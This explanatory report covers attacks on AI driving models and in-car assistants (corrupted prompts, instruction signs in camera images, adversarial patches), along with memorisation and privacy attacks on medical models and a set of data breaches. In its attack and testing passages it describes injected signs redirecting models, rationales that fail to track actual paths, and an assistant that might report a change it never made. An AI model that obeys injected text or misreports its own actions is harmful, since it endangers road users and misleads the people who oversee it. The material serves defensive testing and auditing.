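The half-metre threshold is lenient because the measure includes timing as well as steering. A car at 50 km/h covers half a metre in 0.04 seconds, so an attack can count as successful even if the car follows exactly the right line and is only slightly late. The collision count is a better measure of safety. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 already left the road often in clean runs, so changes in its off-road count are hard to interpret.

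The models' explanations did not reliably indicate their paths. In the open-loop test, the researchers tried up to 100 corruptions on each of 195 samples. The corruptions substantially changed the explanation in 83.6% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 42.2% for Alpamayo 1.5, but changed the path enough to count as a change in only 33.6% and 11.5%. The sizes of the two changes were only weakly correlated. A safety monitor that reads the explanation could therefore raise an alarm over a good path or approve a bad one.

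The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often corruption changed the explanations in closed-loop tests. For Alpamayo 1, the main text gives 48% to 62%, depending on which part of the explanation the researchers examined, but a later table gives 78% to 90% at the default setting. The path results don't have this inconsistency.

Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA trained further with reinforcement learning, was harder to attack in most tests. But successful path attacks raised its open-loop collision rate from zero to 10.7%, while the rate for Alpamayo 1 rose from 9.8% to 15.6%. The researchers suggest that the extra training may make the remaining failures more dangerous. The evidence for this is weak, because path attacks on Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded on only about 22 of 195 samples (11.5%), and 10.7% of 22 is two or three collisions.

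Some corruptions made the model write much longer explanations. In the open-loop test, the explanation at least doubled in length in 24.8% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 10.2% for Alpamayo 1.5. Running time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, so these results are better evidence for a delay attack than the word counts in the reflection-backdoor study. The model occasionally wrote no explanation, but this never happened in the closed-loop runs.

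A simple text normaliser made the attacks less successful. Before the text reached the model, the normaliser put it in lower case, removed unusual characters, fixed the spacing and replaced each damaged word with the closest match from a small vocabulary. For Alpamayo 1, this cut the success rate of attacks on the overall explanation from 83.6% to 42.8% and also lowered the rate for paths. The normaliser adds almost no delay and doesn't call a second model.

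The normaliser suits a prompt with a few predictable words better than a passenger's unscripted speech, which may include any street or business name. Teymoorianfard and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who knows how it works. It also can't stop a correctly spelled malicious command or a sign in the camera's view. Shortening the prompt may help too, since corruption changed the path in 15.4% of samples with a 12-token prompt and 53.0% with a 51-token one.

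It is less clear how an attacker would get the corrupted text into a car. The researchers suggest speech recognition and in-car dialogue systems as possible sources, but they altered the text directly instead of testing with audio. Speech recognition software usually mistakes one real word for another and seldom produces scrambled letters. The main experiments also corrupted the system and user prompts, which a car's software might supply without passenger input. Someone able to change those prompts might have easier ways to interfere with the car.

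### Why one study's models obeyed written commands and the other's did not

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave Alpamayo malicious instructions in clean, correctly spelled text. These had little effect, with an average path error of 0.84 to 0.88 metres, slightly lower than the 0.93 metres with neutral text. This result seems to conflict with *CHAI*, where signs often changed a model's decision, but the experiments differ in several ways.

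| | Signs in *CHAI* | Clean malicious text in *ReasonBreak* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o and InternVL, general-purpose models | Alpamayo, a driving model |
| Channel | Words in the camera image | Text prompt |
| Task | Choose an action or object in words | Produce a path and an explanation |
| Attacker's effort | Search for effective words and colours | Ready-made prompts, with no search |

The difference in models probably matters most. Developers train GPT-4o to follow all kinds of written instructions, and in the driving task it chooses an action in words. Alpamayo learned to produce paths. If nearly all its training examples came with the same prompt, the prompt's meaning would have been little help in choosing a path, so the model could have learned to ignore it. Unfamiliar characters could still disrupt its calculations. The results fit this explanation, because corrupted prompts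 changed the path about as often when they were neutral (33.6% of samples) as when they were malicious (35%), but neither study tests it directly.

Attacks that use signs also have an advantage because drivers must obey some of the writing on a road, which gives a model good reason to treat a sign as evidence. The attacker also needs to change only one word of GPT-4o's answer, whereas a path consists of many positions that depend mainly on the camera images. The signs didn't always work. In two published examples, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to go on, and the attack succeeded only after the researchers changed the colours.

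The two findings are therefore compatible, but a misleading sign could still affect Alpamayo's driving even though commands typed into its prompt did not. A carmaker could test its own model for this by putting the same words in the prompt in one set of closed-loop runs and on a sign in another. It should also test false but correctly spelled navigation commands, since the published experiment only used corrupted ones. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts navigation commands as input, so they may be more likely to affect its driving than a stray instruction in its prompt.

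### Why open-loop and closed-loop results differ

An open-loop test gives the model fixed recordings and scores each output separately. If the model plans a bad turn, the next image still comes from the recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the planned path and produces the next image from the car's new position.

Suppose each plan takes the car 10 centimetres to the left before a new plan replaces it. An open-loop test with a one-metre threshold would count each error as harmless. In a closed-loop test, the car could be a metre off course after ten plans if nothing corrects it. A closed-loop test can also show less harm than an open-loop test, because the model may steer back on course or the car may pass a misleading sign before the error grows.

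The Alpamayo results show why a tester can't convert between open-loop and closed-loop results. The open-loop attacker had up to 100 tries per sample but changed Alpamayo 1's path in only 33.6% of cases. The closed-loop attacker couldn't select the best corruption but succeeded in 72% of runs. Part of the gap comes from how the tests defined success, since the open-loop test required an extra error of one metre. With a one-metre threshold, the closed-loop rate was 58%, which is still much higher, probably because errors can build up over a run and the attacker needs only one sustained deviation at any point in it.

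Clean closed-loop runs also vary, because the simulator has some randomness. Subtracting the error of one clean run doesn't remove all of this variation. Testers should compare pairs of clean runs as well, to see how often chance alone produces a "successful attack".

A test that a paper calls closed-loop may be open-loop in the sense used here. Fernandez and colleagues call their patch experiment closed-loop, but as they describe it, they recorded the car's approach and scored the model's advice on frames taken every half second, so the advice did not move the car. The main CHAI driving results are also open-loop. In a simulated flight, Burbano and colleagues' sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs, while the drone always chose the safe roof without the sign. The test used one pair of roofs and a repeated flight path, so the higher rate doesn't prove that flying made the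 attack stronger.

Open-loop tests take little enough computing that a carmaker can try thousands of signs, patches and wordings. It can then test the most effective ones in closed-loop runs, which should mainly measure collisions, lane departures and near misses.

### What the simulations leave out

The roadside-patch experiment used a single forward camera, whereas many cars have radar, lidar or several cameras. Another sensor could detect a pedestrian that the model misses because of the patch, but adding that sensor to the model's inputs may not be enough. Zeng and colleagues also attacked TransFuser, an older kind of driving model that combines camera images with lidar. By changing only the camera images, they succeeded on 69% of samples in complex traffic and 88% in ordinary traffic. A second sensor may protect a car better if a separate program uses it to check the model's path.

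The patch tests used fixed speeds, 30 km/h at the crossing and 85 km/h on the motorway, so they don't isolate the effect of speed. A patch visible from 30 metres is in view for 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h but only 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h. The car also needs more distance to stop at the higher speed, so a shorter attack could do more harm. The robotic-car test doesn't measure the effect of speed either, because it scored the models' commands on photographs.

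Weather, glare, dirt and fading ink can all change how a printed attack looks. When Fernandez and colleagues designed their patches, they varied the brightness by only 10% in either direction, much less than the difference between noon and dusk. Burbano and colleagues say their signs work in bad weather, and the printed ones worked in poor light. Readable signs may be more durable than patches because, as with road signs, large letters remain legible when the colours change.

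The driving experiments in *CHAI*, *ReasonBreak* and the patch study don't include an independent emergency brake that could override the model. Such a brake might prevent a collision when a sign causes the model to drive on. It would help less if an attack steered the car off the road, and it could not undo a sudden stop that the model triggered in front of a lorry. A carmaker should run each test with the brake on and off. The result with the brake on shows the risk to people on the road, and the result with it off shows how much their safety depends on the brake.

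### Assistants in cars on sale

None of these experiments used the voice assistant of a car on sale, so their success rates do not measure how easily someone could manipulate one. The harm would depend on which functions the assistant can control. An assistant that only answers questions could mislead or distract the driver, while one that sets the navigation could send the car to a different destination.

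A tester should start by listing every function the assistant can call, using the supplier's documentation and a record of the commands sent over the car's internal network. For each function, the tester defines a harmful outcome, such as a changed destination or a window opening at motorway speed. The tester should then try to cause these outcomes through speech from the driver, a passenger, the radio and a phone on speaker, and through any messages, calendar entries or web pages that the assistant reads aloud.

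Testers should score an in-car assistant on the commands that reach the car, because the assistant can report a temperature change it didn't make, or change the destination without mentioning it. They should first try each attack in a parked car, then repeat the successful ones on a closed track or in a test rig that simulates driving, because some functions may behave differently while the car is moving.

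The assistant and the driving model also need to be tested together. If the assistant turns a passenger's request into a text navigation command, it could pass a false or corrupted command to a model such as Alpamayo 1.5. Testing each component alone could miss this problem, because the request to the assistant and the command to the driving model would both look ordinary.

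## Measuring and reducing what a model reveals about its training data

A model can leak the records it was trained on. Even if a hospital or carmaker secures the original files, the model's parameters may retain parts of them, and anyone who can query the model can try to extract those parts. The risk is greatest when a vendor or hospital trains a model further on the hospital's patient data, because the model can then memorise those patients' notes.

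### Why models memorise

Training adjusts a language model's parameters to make each next token in the training text more probable. The model can get better at predicting a phrase such as "no known drug allergies" by learning how clinicians write. No general rule predicts a particular patient's date of birth, so the model can learn to predict it better only by storing it.

Repetition in the training data gives a model more chances to memorise it. Earlier studies reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) consistently found more extractable text in larger models and in models whose training data contained more repeats. Clinical records contain many repeats because clinicians copy old notes into new ones. Training on the same data several times has much the same effect as adding extra copies. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion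 Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, found that training an image generator for too long made it memorise more scans.

The review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that models also memorise rare sequences at much higher rates than common ones. This effect and the effect of repetition can apply to the same text. For example, an unusual diagnosis that one patient's doctors copy from note to note for ten years is rare in the corpus but repeated throughout that patient's record.

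Model size has a large effect on what a model reveals about its training data, but the effect is hard to isolate. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained four image classifiers of increasing capacity on skin photographs and measured the share of records whose presence in the training data an attacker could infer almost perfectly. The share was zero for the smallest model, then rose to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for the larger ones. But the last two models had the same architecture and differed in image resolution, so the final increase probably comes more from image detail than from model size.

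A model can retain details that its task never requires it to produce. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies tasks such as classification, in which personal details appear only in the input. A model fine-tuned to assign billing codes may therefore have memorized patients' names.

### How the attacks work

When researchers test for *extraction* by giving a model the opening of a record, they usually have it pick the most probable token at each step. An attacker can instead repeat the prompt many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and may recover more.

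*Membership inference* determines whether a record was in a model's training data by exploiting the slightly higher confidence that models tend to have on records they trained on. The attacker collects or trains reference models, some trained on the target record and some not, and compares their confidence on that record with the attacked model's. Learning that someone was in the data can itself be harmful. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, where membership reveals that a person has cancer.

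The attack no longer needs much computing power. Knolle and colleagues used a single ready-made reference model to attack two public chest X-ray models, and achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, which may have made them easier or harder to tell apart than patients from the same hospital.

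In *attribute inference*, an attacker uses the model to infer an unknown fact, such as a patient's HIV status, from facts the attacker already has, such as the patient's age and medicines. A correct answer may come from the patient's own record or from an ordinary medical pattern, and this distinction matters in almost all the studies below.

### From blank-filling models to patient scans

In an early test, attempts to recover patients' conditions from a model largely failed. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT, a model that fills in blanks in text, on the de-identified MIMIC-III notes, with invented names replacing the ones that had been removed. For 27,906 patients whose names appeared in the notes, they gave BERT the name and had it score possible conditions. The smaller version of BERT reached an AUC of 0.61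 on diagnosis codes. An attacker would have done better by ranking the conditions by how common they were, which gave 0.93.

Lehman and colleagues found that adding the patient's name to every sentence of the notes barely helped the attack. But they tried only simple methods, and they warned that models designed to generate text might memorise more. They advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified data.

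Dar and colleagues found far more memorisation in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on four sets of scans, had each model generate as many scans as it had trained on, and used software to find copies. Each range in the table covers two diffusion models.

| Scans | Number used in training | Training scans that the model reproduced | Synthetic scans that were copies |
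|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 40.5–43.8% | 83.1–91.7% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2–48.2% | 76.1–87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8–30.8% | 37.3–51.0% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies. These figures include some false alarms, since a manual check of samples found that the software had wrongly flagged about 5% to 15% of the new images as copies. Some of the MRI copies preserved the overall anatomy but lost fine detail. A copied scan carries no name, so an attacker would need something to match it with, such as another scan of the same patient.

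The training sets were small by current standards. Dar and colleagues found that more data, smaller models and varied versions of each scan all reduced memorisation. On X-rays, an older type of image generator produced essentially no copies, and its images were nearly as good.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes. They gave the model the start of a patient's history, without the codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and measured how well it predicted that diagnosis. The table gives the AUCs.

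| Given to the model | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Any good predictor improves with more information, so the rising scores are weak evidence of memorisation. One patient's prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another prompt described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls, yet 31% of the generated histories included alcohol abuse, which is more suggestive of memorisation. Membership inference on 10,000 records found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

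### What an appointment reminder can unlock

The strongest evidence on clinical text comes from *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* by Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, for three passes over 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. They then gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note.

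For each of six sensitive diagnoses, one test compared the model's performance on about 200 patients from the training data and 200 similar patients from outside it. Only a better result on the training group indicates memorization, because a model that does equally well on both groups is predicting the diagnosis.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC for training patients | Advantage over similar outsiders |
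|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.223 |

The details in the last row appear in a typical appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk could see. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage copied from the patient's records, and those notes drew on 2.81 different visits on average. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

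The researchers chose conditions that would show the problem clearly. Every training patient had at least one of the sensitive diagnoses, the notes contained real names, and the model had no further training to refuse such requests, so a finished product might leak less. The study still shows that the 2021 result does not apply to all models, because a current model revealed sensitive information to someone who had never seen the patient's notes.

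### Recovering a record or learning a secret

A long copied passage may reveal nothing about a particular patient. When the model was given appointment details, 36% of the tokens it copied were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Ronaghi and colleagues also found that 45% of the copied passages occurred in more than one patient's notes. An audit that counted only matching text would therefore exaggerate the harm. It could also miss harm, because a model can disclose that a patient has HIV by naming a medicine, without copying a sentence.

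The AUCs are also limited because Ronaghi and colleagues calculated them only from generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. For abortion, that was about a third of the notes, averaged over all levels of attacker knowledge. When the model attributed an abortion to a patient from appointment details, it was right 98% of the time, but about half of the tested patients had one in their records, compared with 7.7% in the full training corpus. With the same error rates, an attacker who picked patients at random from that corpus would be right about 80% of the time. Attributions that accurate could still ruin someone's life, and about one in five would be false.

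An auditor can sort each disclosure by asking whether the attacker already knew the information, whether the model would have guessed the same about a similar person outside the training data, and whether the disclosure could harm the person it describes. If a model completes a routine blood panel for someone who already holds half the record, it has memorised text, but the disclosure does little harm.

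Memorisation can also harm a patient without an attacker. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a different random half of the same patients. For each patient's later records, they compared the predictions of models trained on that patient's earlier records with those of models that were not. For some later records, the estimated probability of a condition differed by more than 70 percentage points, and a few effects persisted for over 25 years.

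In simulated use, the models trained on a patient's earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition in that patient. They did better when the patient's health had not changed, so a trial with many returning patients could make a model look better than it is. The increase in missed diagnoses was modest, and nobody has measured the effect in real care. The models were classifiers, and whether the effect could also occur in generative models that draft reports still needs testing.

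### Driving video and location traces

There is much less evidence about vehicle data. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) applies membership inference to four models that generate location traces. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adapts the attack to models that output actions, testing either a single step or a whole recorded episode. An episode counts as training data if a chosen share of its steps were used in training.

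Both papers address membership, which is a narrower question than whether a model can reproduce a recording. Published attempts to extract memorised driving video, comparable to the work on patient scans, are hard to find. Carmakers still have reason for concern, because many video generators use diffusion and fleet data, much like copied notes, combines rarity and repetition. A commuter's car might record the same driveway hundreds of times a year while no other car in the fleet does. Blurring faces and number plates wouldn't hide that the car's route starts at the same house every morning.

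Defences against other attacks may make a model reveal more about its training data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that models trained to resist adversarial examples are particularly vulnerable to membership inference. A carmaker that trains a model this way should repeat its privacy audit afterwards.

### Auditing a model

Every audit for memorized training data needs comparable records that the developer kept out of training. In *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models given the long opening of a question often completed the rest, with exact matches in roughly 10% to 65% of cases. This happened with both training and test questions, so an auditor who tried only training questions would have mistaken ordinary prediction for memorization.

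Another approach is to plant test records, often called canaries, whose content nobody could predict. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. After training, they measured the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct label when choosing between the two, and calculated a score:

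score = 2*p* − 1

A score of 1 means the model was certain and right, −1 that it was certain and wrong, and 0 that it had no preference. Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained a small model on 1,000 patients. The average score was 0.969 for these patients and −0.002 for 28,560 others. The model was often confident about the other patients too, but it was wrong as often as it was right. The experiment confirms that the test detects memorisation in a model that was bound to have memorised a lot, but they have yet to try it on a normally trained model.

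To test whether a model that drafts notes memorises its training data, a hospital could add invented patients with random record numbers to that data, some appearing once and others 10 or 100 times. After training, the hospital would check how the model ranks each patient's number against 999 random alternatives. By chance, the patient's number would rank first once in 1,000 tries, so ranking first much more often would indicate memorisation. Comparing patients who appear once, 10 times and 100 times would show how much repetition memorisation requires. A carmaker could run the same test by adding invented signs to recorded street scenes.

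An auditor should also report the share of training patients that a membership attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate. Suppose an attack identifies 20 of 1,000 training patients with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.51, which looks harmless because guessing alone scores 0.5. But at a threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1% of patients outside the training data, the attack still identifies about 2.1% of the training patients, 21 times as many as guessing would. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 10,000 patients outside the training data, because among 1,000 that rate corresponds to a single person.

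Even this measure can hide individuals. In their privacy audit, Knolle and colleagues therefore trained 200 models per dataset and calculated an AUC for each record *x*:

AUC(*x*) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' confidence, on a log-odds scale, when *x* was in the training data. μ₀ and σ₀ are the corresponding values when it was not, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 0.2, the AUC is 0.56. If the means differ by 3, the AUC is 0.98, and an attacker can almost always infer whether that person's data was used in training.

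Across seven medical datasets, the attack was near-perfect on a few patients even where its overall performance was close to guessing. Small groups were often over-represented among these patients. In one emergency-department dataset, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people with low incomes, appeared among the most exposed 1% of records more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. In another dataset, mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected.

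Training 200 models is realistic for a small classifier but not for a large language model. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim that training a few models to imitate the target gives better results than existing attacks with less than 5% of the computation. A poor result from any attack sets only a lower limit on the leakage, since a better attack may reveal more.

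### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits leakage whatever attack comes along. It requires some randomness in training, so that the same data could produce many slightly different models. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's record. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models:

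Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

In a pure guarantee δ is zero, so adding or removing the record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a patient was in the data or not, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies those odds by how much likelier that model was with the patient's record than without it. The guarantee caps this factor at e^ε, so the attacker's certainty can't exceed:

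e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With ε = 1, the cap is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. With ε = 8, the factor is 2,981 and the cap is 99.97%. The cap is lower for an attacker who starts with less suspicion.

| ε | Most the odds can grow | Cap on certainty, starting at 50% | Cap on certainty, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

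A vendor that advertises differential privacy at ε = 8 therefore guarantees very little protection against a determined attacker, although real attacks may fall well short of the cap. The value of δ also matters, because a method that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. If δ were one divided by the number of records, as in both Knolle studies, that method would publish one record on average. Normal training doesn't publish records this way, but a hospital should ask for a much smaller δ.

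Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they train the model. At each step, the training software calculates how each example would change the model's parameters, shrinks any change above a set limit, sums the changes and adds random noise. It also tracks the total privacy loss, because each step reveals a little more about the training data.

The guarantee covers one unit of data, and the developer chooses that unit. If each note has a pure guarantee of ε = 1, a patient with ten notes has only ε = 10, which raises the 73% cap to 99.995%. In Knolle and colleagues' study of returning patients, protecting individual records at ε = 1 still left significant changes in many later predictions. When they protected whole patients, they found no affected later records in one heart-recording dataset at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and only two at ε = 1,000. These results suggest that a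 loose guarantee can work well in practice, but only an audit can show whether it has worked for a particular model.

Differential privacy doesn't hide general medical knowledge. If a model learns from thousands of patients that people who take a certain medicine usually have HIV, an attacker who knows that someone takes it can still infer that they probably have HIV, whether or not their notes were in the training data.

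### What it costs in accuracy

The noise affects unusual patterns most, because few examples support them. In both Knolle studies, stronger protection reduced memorisation, and in the second it also reduced diagnostic performance. The researchers had to shrink their model from 14 million parameters to 1.9 million to keep the computing manageable. They probably overstate the loss from protecting whole patients, because they did this by keeping only one record per patient. They also cite recent work in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy very little.

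*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) finds that differential privacy reliably reduces membership inference but can severely reduce accuracy for under-represented groups. Average accuracy can hide this loss. Those groups are often also the most exposed without protection, so either choice can harm them. Before choosing ε, a hospital should compare models trained with and without differential privacy on each patient group and each rare condition that matters to it.

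### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Removes names, dates and other identifiers before training | Checking by staff and some lost context | Remaining details can still single someone out |
| Deduplication | Removes repeated passages before training | Computing and some lost changes between notes | Leaves unique records as they are |
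| Differentially private training | Limits and blurs each person's effect on the model | Accuracy and computing | ε is too large, or covers records instead of patients |
| Federated learning | Sites train locally and share only parameter changes | Coordination between sites | The shared changes and the final model can both leak |
| Synthetic data | Replaces real records with generated ones | Lower realism | The generator copies its training data |
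| Unlearning | Removes a record's influence from a finished model | Retraining or extensive testing | Traces of the record remain |

De-identification is the obvious first step for clinical notes. The appointment-reminder attack depended on the model having linked names, dates and clinics to diagnoses, so removing those identifiers should make it much harder, though Ronaghi and colleagues haven't tested this. Software misses some identifiers, more often for some demographic groups than for others. Details left in the notes, such as a job, a small town and an unusual illness, can together identify a person. De-identification also makes it harder for a hospital to tell which returning patients' later results the model might distort.

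Deduplication takes little compute and suits hospital notes. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study, 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. But exact matching misses a copied paragraph with one word changed, while looser matching may delete an important change, such as a new dose.

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each site trains on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a coordinator. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) cites work that reconstructed training examples from these changes, and other work that extracted other participants' personal details from the final model. Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning does not protect the finished model against membership inference. It solves a data governance problem,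 and hospitals that also want privacy need to combine it with differential privacy.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* also describes an attacker who tampers with training so that a model memorises a secret the attacker has never seen. In one demonstration, the attack extracted a Social Security number from a small GPT-2 model despite differentially private training. A single success doesn't disprove the privacy guarantee, because extraction can still happen when ε is large or the secret occurs in many records. But it shows that knowing a model is "differentially private" is not enough to judge its protection without those numbers.

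Synthetic data protects patients only if the generator hasn't memorised their records, and Dar and colleagues' results show how badly that assumption can fail. Developers often check for memorisation by measuring how closely synthetic records resemble real ones. Stibbe and colleagues reviewed four generators of health records and found a reported membership inference test for each, but the tests differed in how they represented patients and ran the attack, so their results can't be compared. The tests also relied on averages. The safest approach is to train the generator with differential privacy at the patient level, because anything it then produces has the same guarantee.

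Unlearning aims to remove the influence of data a model has already been trained on, for instance when a patient withdraws consent. The reliable method is to retrain from scratch without the record, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. A developer can reduce this by training separate models on separate portions of the data, so that only the model trained on that record needs retraining. Faster methods adjust the existing parameters until the model stops reproducing the record, but its outputs can still reveal that the record was in the training data. The developer should therefore run a membership test on the removed record and compare the result with models that were never trained on it. Downloaded copies of the old version still contain the patient's data, and someone who can query both versions may be able to work out what the developer removed.

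## Protecting stored patient and vehicle data

Someone who copies stored files gets whole records, often with names attached, without having to extract anything from a trained model. Generative systems create more of these files because each step between input and output can save its own copy of the data.

### The copies a system makes

A note-taking product records the audio of a patient visit, transcribes it, sends the transcript to a model and saves the draft note. The finished note goes into the medical record, which the hospital has to keep for years. Software may then split the note into passages for a retrieval index, the searchable store that an assistant draws on, and any server that handles the text may log some of it. A car can produce cabin recordings, camera clips and messages reporting its location.

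How long each copy lasts depends on contracts and settings, so the last column gives the usual reason it survives.

| Copy | Who usually holds it | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning sets | Developer, hospital or labelling contractor | As long as the developer may want to retrain the model |
| Prompts and answers | Product vendor and model provider | Days to indefinitely, depending on the type of account |
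| Audio and transcripts | Note-taking vendor | Until someone has checked the note, or longer if the vendor uses them for development |
| Retrieval index | Hospital or product vendor | Until software rebuilds the index, even if someone has deleted the original document |
| Logs | Hospital, vendor and cloud company | Often longer than the data they describe, because they have their own settings |
| Backups | Vendor or its cloud company | Until newer backups replace them, sometimes after the contract has ended |
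| Fleet video and location | Carmaker, its software company and labelling contractors | Possibly years, because developers replay recordings to test new versions |

According to *AI Use in Patient Care*, Johns Hopkins Medicine's note-taking tool keeps each recording temporarily on a secure server. The recording is used to make the transcript, check the output and improve the product, and the system then routinely deletes both recording and transcript. The page gives no retention period. A hospital should ask a vendor exactly what "improve the product" involves, since audio moved into a development dataset may not be deleted on schedule.

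Fleet video also captures people who did not buy the car, and pedestrians have no account through which to turn collection off. Volkswagen planned to start collecting images and sensor readings of the surroundings from customers' cars in late 2024, according to *Datenschutzbehörden im Austausch mit der Volkswagen AG über neuartige Datenverarbeitung in Kundenfahrzeugen* (2024) by BayLDA, Bavaria's data protection authority. It may also be hard to tell from the car's brand which organisation is legally responsible for the video. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, says in its *Datenschutzbestimmungen für die Aufzeichnung von Videodaten* (2026) that it is responsible for video recorded to develop driver assistance. Lower Saxony's regulator had already fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over research drives, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022).

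Hospitals can easily forget that a former vendor may still hold copies of their patient data. The US hospital group AdventHealth stopped using the record system made by Cerner, now Oracle Health, in 2024. An intruder broke into Oracle's old Cerner systems in January 2025, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health data breach ensnares AdventHealth* reports that AdventHealth had to notify patients. The breach also affected Tri-City Medical Center in California. Sharp HealthCare's *Notice of Oracle Health/Cerner security incident* (2026) states that the breach did not affect Tri-City's own systems, but that the data involved may include diagnoses, test results and Social Security numbers.

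### Four breaches

| Incident | Data involved | Route | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Bayview, 2026 | 3,182 patients | A worker uploaded a spreadsheet | A public AI tool received it |
| Monument Health, 2026 | Over 100 patient records | A physician entered details | A clinical AI tool received them |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About 192.7 million people | Criminals used a stolen login | None reported |
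| Volkswagen group, 2024 | About 800,000 electric cars | A memory dump exposed storage credentials | None reported |

Only the Johns Hopkins and Monument incidents involved AI, and nobody attacked a model in either case. The other two incidents show only the danger of large data stores, which generative systems can make larger.

The Johns Hopkins spreadsheet listed patients treated between May and September 2026, with their names, record numbers, departments and medicines. WMAR-2 News' *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,000+ patients after data sent to AI tool* (2026) reports that the hospital discovered the upload on 21 September, the day it happened. CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* (2026) reports that the hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, conversation and file from the tool's history, and asked the company behind the tool to delete the data. But Infobae's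 *Johns Hopkins Bayview advierte a sus pacientes sobre una filtración de datos* (2026) notes that the hospital has not named the company or said whether it confirmed the deletion. Clearing a chat history removes what the user can see but may leave copies in the provider's logs and backups.

A similar upload happened in a research project that had passed an ethics review. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that on 25 May a file with record numbers, birth dates and some orthopaedic details went to an outside AI platform by mistake.

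Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026), citing the news site STAT, reports that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into the tool to get help with clinical decisions.

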